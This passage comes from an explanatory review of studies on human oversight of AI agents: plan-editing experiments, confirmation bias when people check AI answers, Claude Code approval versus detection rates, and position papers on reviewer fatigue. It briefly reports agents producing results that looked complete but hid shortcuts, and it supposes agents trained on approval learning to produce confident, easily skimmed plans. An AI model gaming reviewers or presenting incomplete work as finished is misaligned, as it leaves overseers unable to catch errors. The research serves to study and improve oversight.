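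Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. If we average the published results for the two groups that couldn't edit plans, participants distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, so their sensitivity (d′) to the difference was zero.

Some of this trust was warranted. The researchers rated the plan for paying a credit card bill as flawed, yet it led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced. That plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it missed one of them every time unless someone edited the plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, only 11% and 20% of people distrusted it.

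Letting people edit the currency exchange plan raised its success rate only from zero to about 12%. But editing lowered the average quality of all three sound plans, and the success rate for the alarm fell from about 92% to 79%. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. The many editing buttons may have led people to think that the plans needed editing, but the experiment can't show whether that was the reason.

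The agent's plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually then selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan couldn't have caught this mistake because it happened later. When participants could step in during the task, the success rate rose from about 5% to 22%, but most people still let the wrong itinerary through. Across all six tasks, neither involvement in planning nor involvement during the task reliably improved results, and both made the work more demanding.

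### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

People might catch more mistakes if they had time to investigate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants estimated the answer, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up.

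The group with the list answered 73% correctly and the group without it 74%, so after their research people were about as accurate as if they had accepted every AI answer. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, though confidence rose less for those. The same happened among participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

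Even a careful reasoner would sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose she starts out 75% confident in an answer that rests on ten claims, one of which is false if the answer is wrong, and she checks three at random. If the answer is wrong, she has a 30% chance of finding the false claim. If all three claims prove true, her confidence should rise to 81%. But averaged over all wrong answers, including those where she finds the false claim, her confidence should fall to about 57%. An average rise in confidence in wrong answers therefore suggests that participants gave too much weight to the true claims they checked or overlooked the false ones.

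Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 main participants, and two did worse than almost all of them. Ten people are too few to show whether the AI's answers lowered the main participants' scores, but their results do show that a good researcher could answer the questions.

Reading arguments for both possible answers may help people notice when an AI is wrong. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 participants questioned an AI about four problems, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. The arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, and participants as a whole were less accurate than the AI alone (71% against 75%). But when the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than those who hadn't. The researchers hadn't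 planned this comparison in advance, so the benefit still needs to be confirmed.

### Why an approval rate isn't a detection rate

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in everyday work, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take another action. They reject 39% of the plans it presents.

Neither figure shows how many bad decisions people catch. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous.

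| | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Careless user | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |

Either user could have an approval rate of 97%. The high rejection rate for plans is just as ambiguous. Users may reject a plan because they found a fault in it, or because reading it reminded them of something they forgot to ask for.

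To measure detection, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 3% of them, like ordinary users, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their response bias (c) about 1.5, a very strong leaning towards approval.

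Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in making human review look weak. The testers were working in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. The decline over a session may not be due to fatigue alone, since people who approve everything quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth request. Still, the commands were chosen to be obviously dangerous, and the testers knew they were being evaluated.

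As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer of its actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. But experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's figures from February 2026, reported in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. However, people also interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how often they catch bad decisions.

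### Is human review failing?

Two position papers from the summer of 2026 argue that companies rely on human reviewers without giving them what they need to do the job. Samir Passi is an author of both, so they aren't fully independent of each other.

Passi and Singh argue that reviewers need to know what an agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. A pause button is little use to a reviewer who can't tell when to press it. In their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks, some results looked complete until closer review showed that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh expect such failures to become rarer but harder to notice as agents improve. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight, for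 example by keeping records that others can inspect and by giving reviewers time, training and authority.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say people who spend their days approving an agent's actions lose their concentration and the skills they need to judge its work. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train the agent, tired reviewers could reward confident plans that are easy to skim, and the agent could then produce more of them.

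Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't report a measured case. Much of their evidence for the loss of skill comes from older kinds of automation or from early research on other tasks, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. That study didn't test whether anyone became worse at catching an agent's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence of adaptation, but it would be stronger evidence if anyone knew whether they interrupted at the right moments. To the objection that better displays and records will solve the problem,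 Mitchell and colleagues reply that these are necessary but that no display can cure the fatigue of a long session.

Their remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into a single review, planting known errors, and scheduling breaks. They also propose that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work. They did not test these measures. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. The plan-editing experiment is another reason to test such measures before adopting them, since giving people more to do made some good plans worse.

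Better-designed review may work better, because most of these failures involved a particular way of asking people to check. Reading a short list of the agent's assumptions is a different task from answering a fiftieth permission request. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies valued such a list, and some used it to find errors. They also wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and which other options it had passed over. People can use this kind of information to tell right answers from wrong ones, which they can't do with a list of sensible steps. It also lets users add a preference they left out of the request, such as going to the aquarium only at weekends, which even a flawless agent could not have worked out.

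So far, the evidence for this is more about what people say helps them than about what they catch. The interface in the final study also listed assumptions, and people still missed 11 of the 24 wrong results. But its ticks repeated the agent's own claims. An interface whose ticks came from an independent check, such as comparing each price with the aquarium's website, would be a fairer test of whether better design helps people catch more errors.
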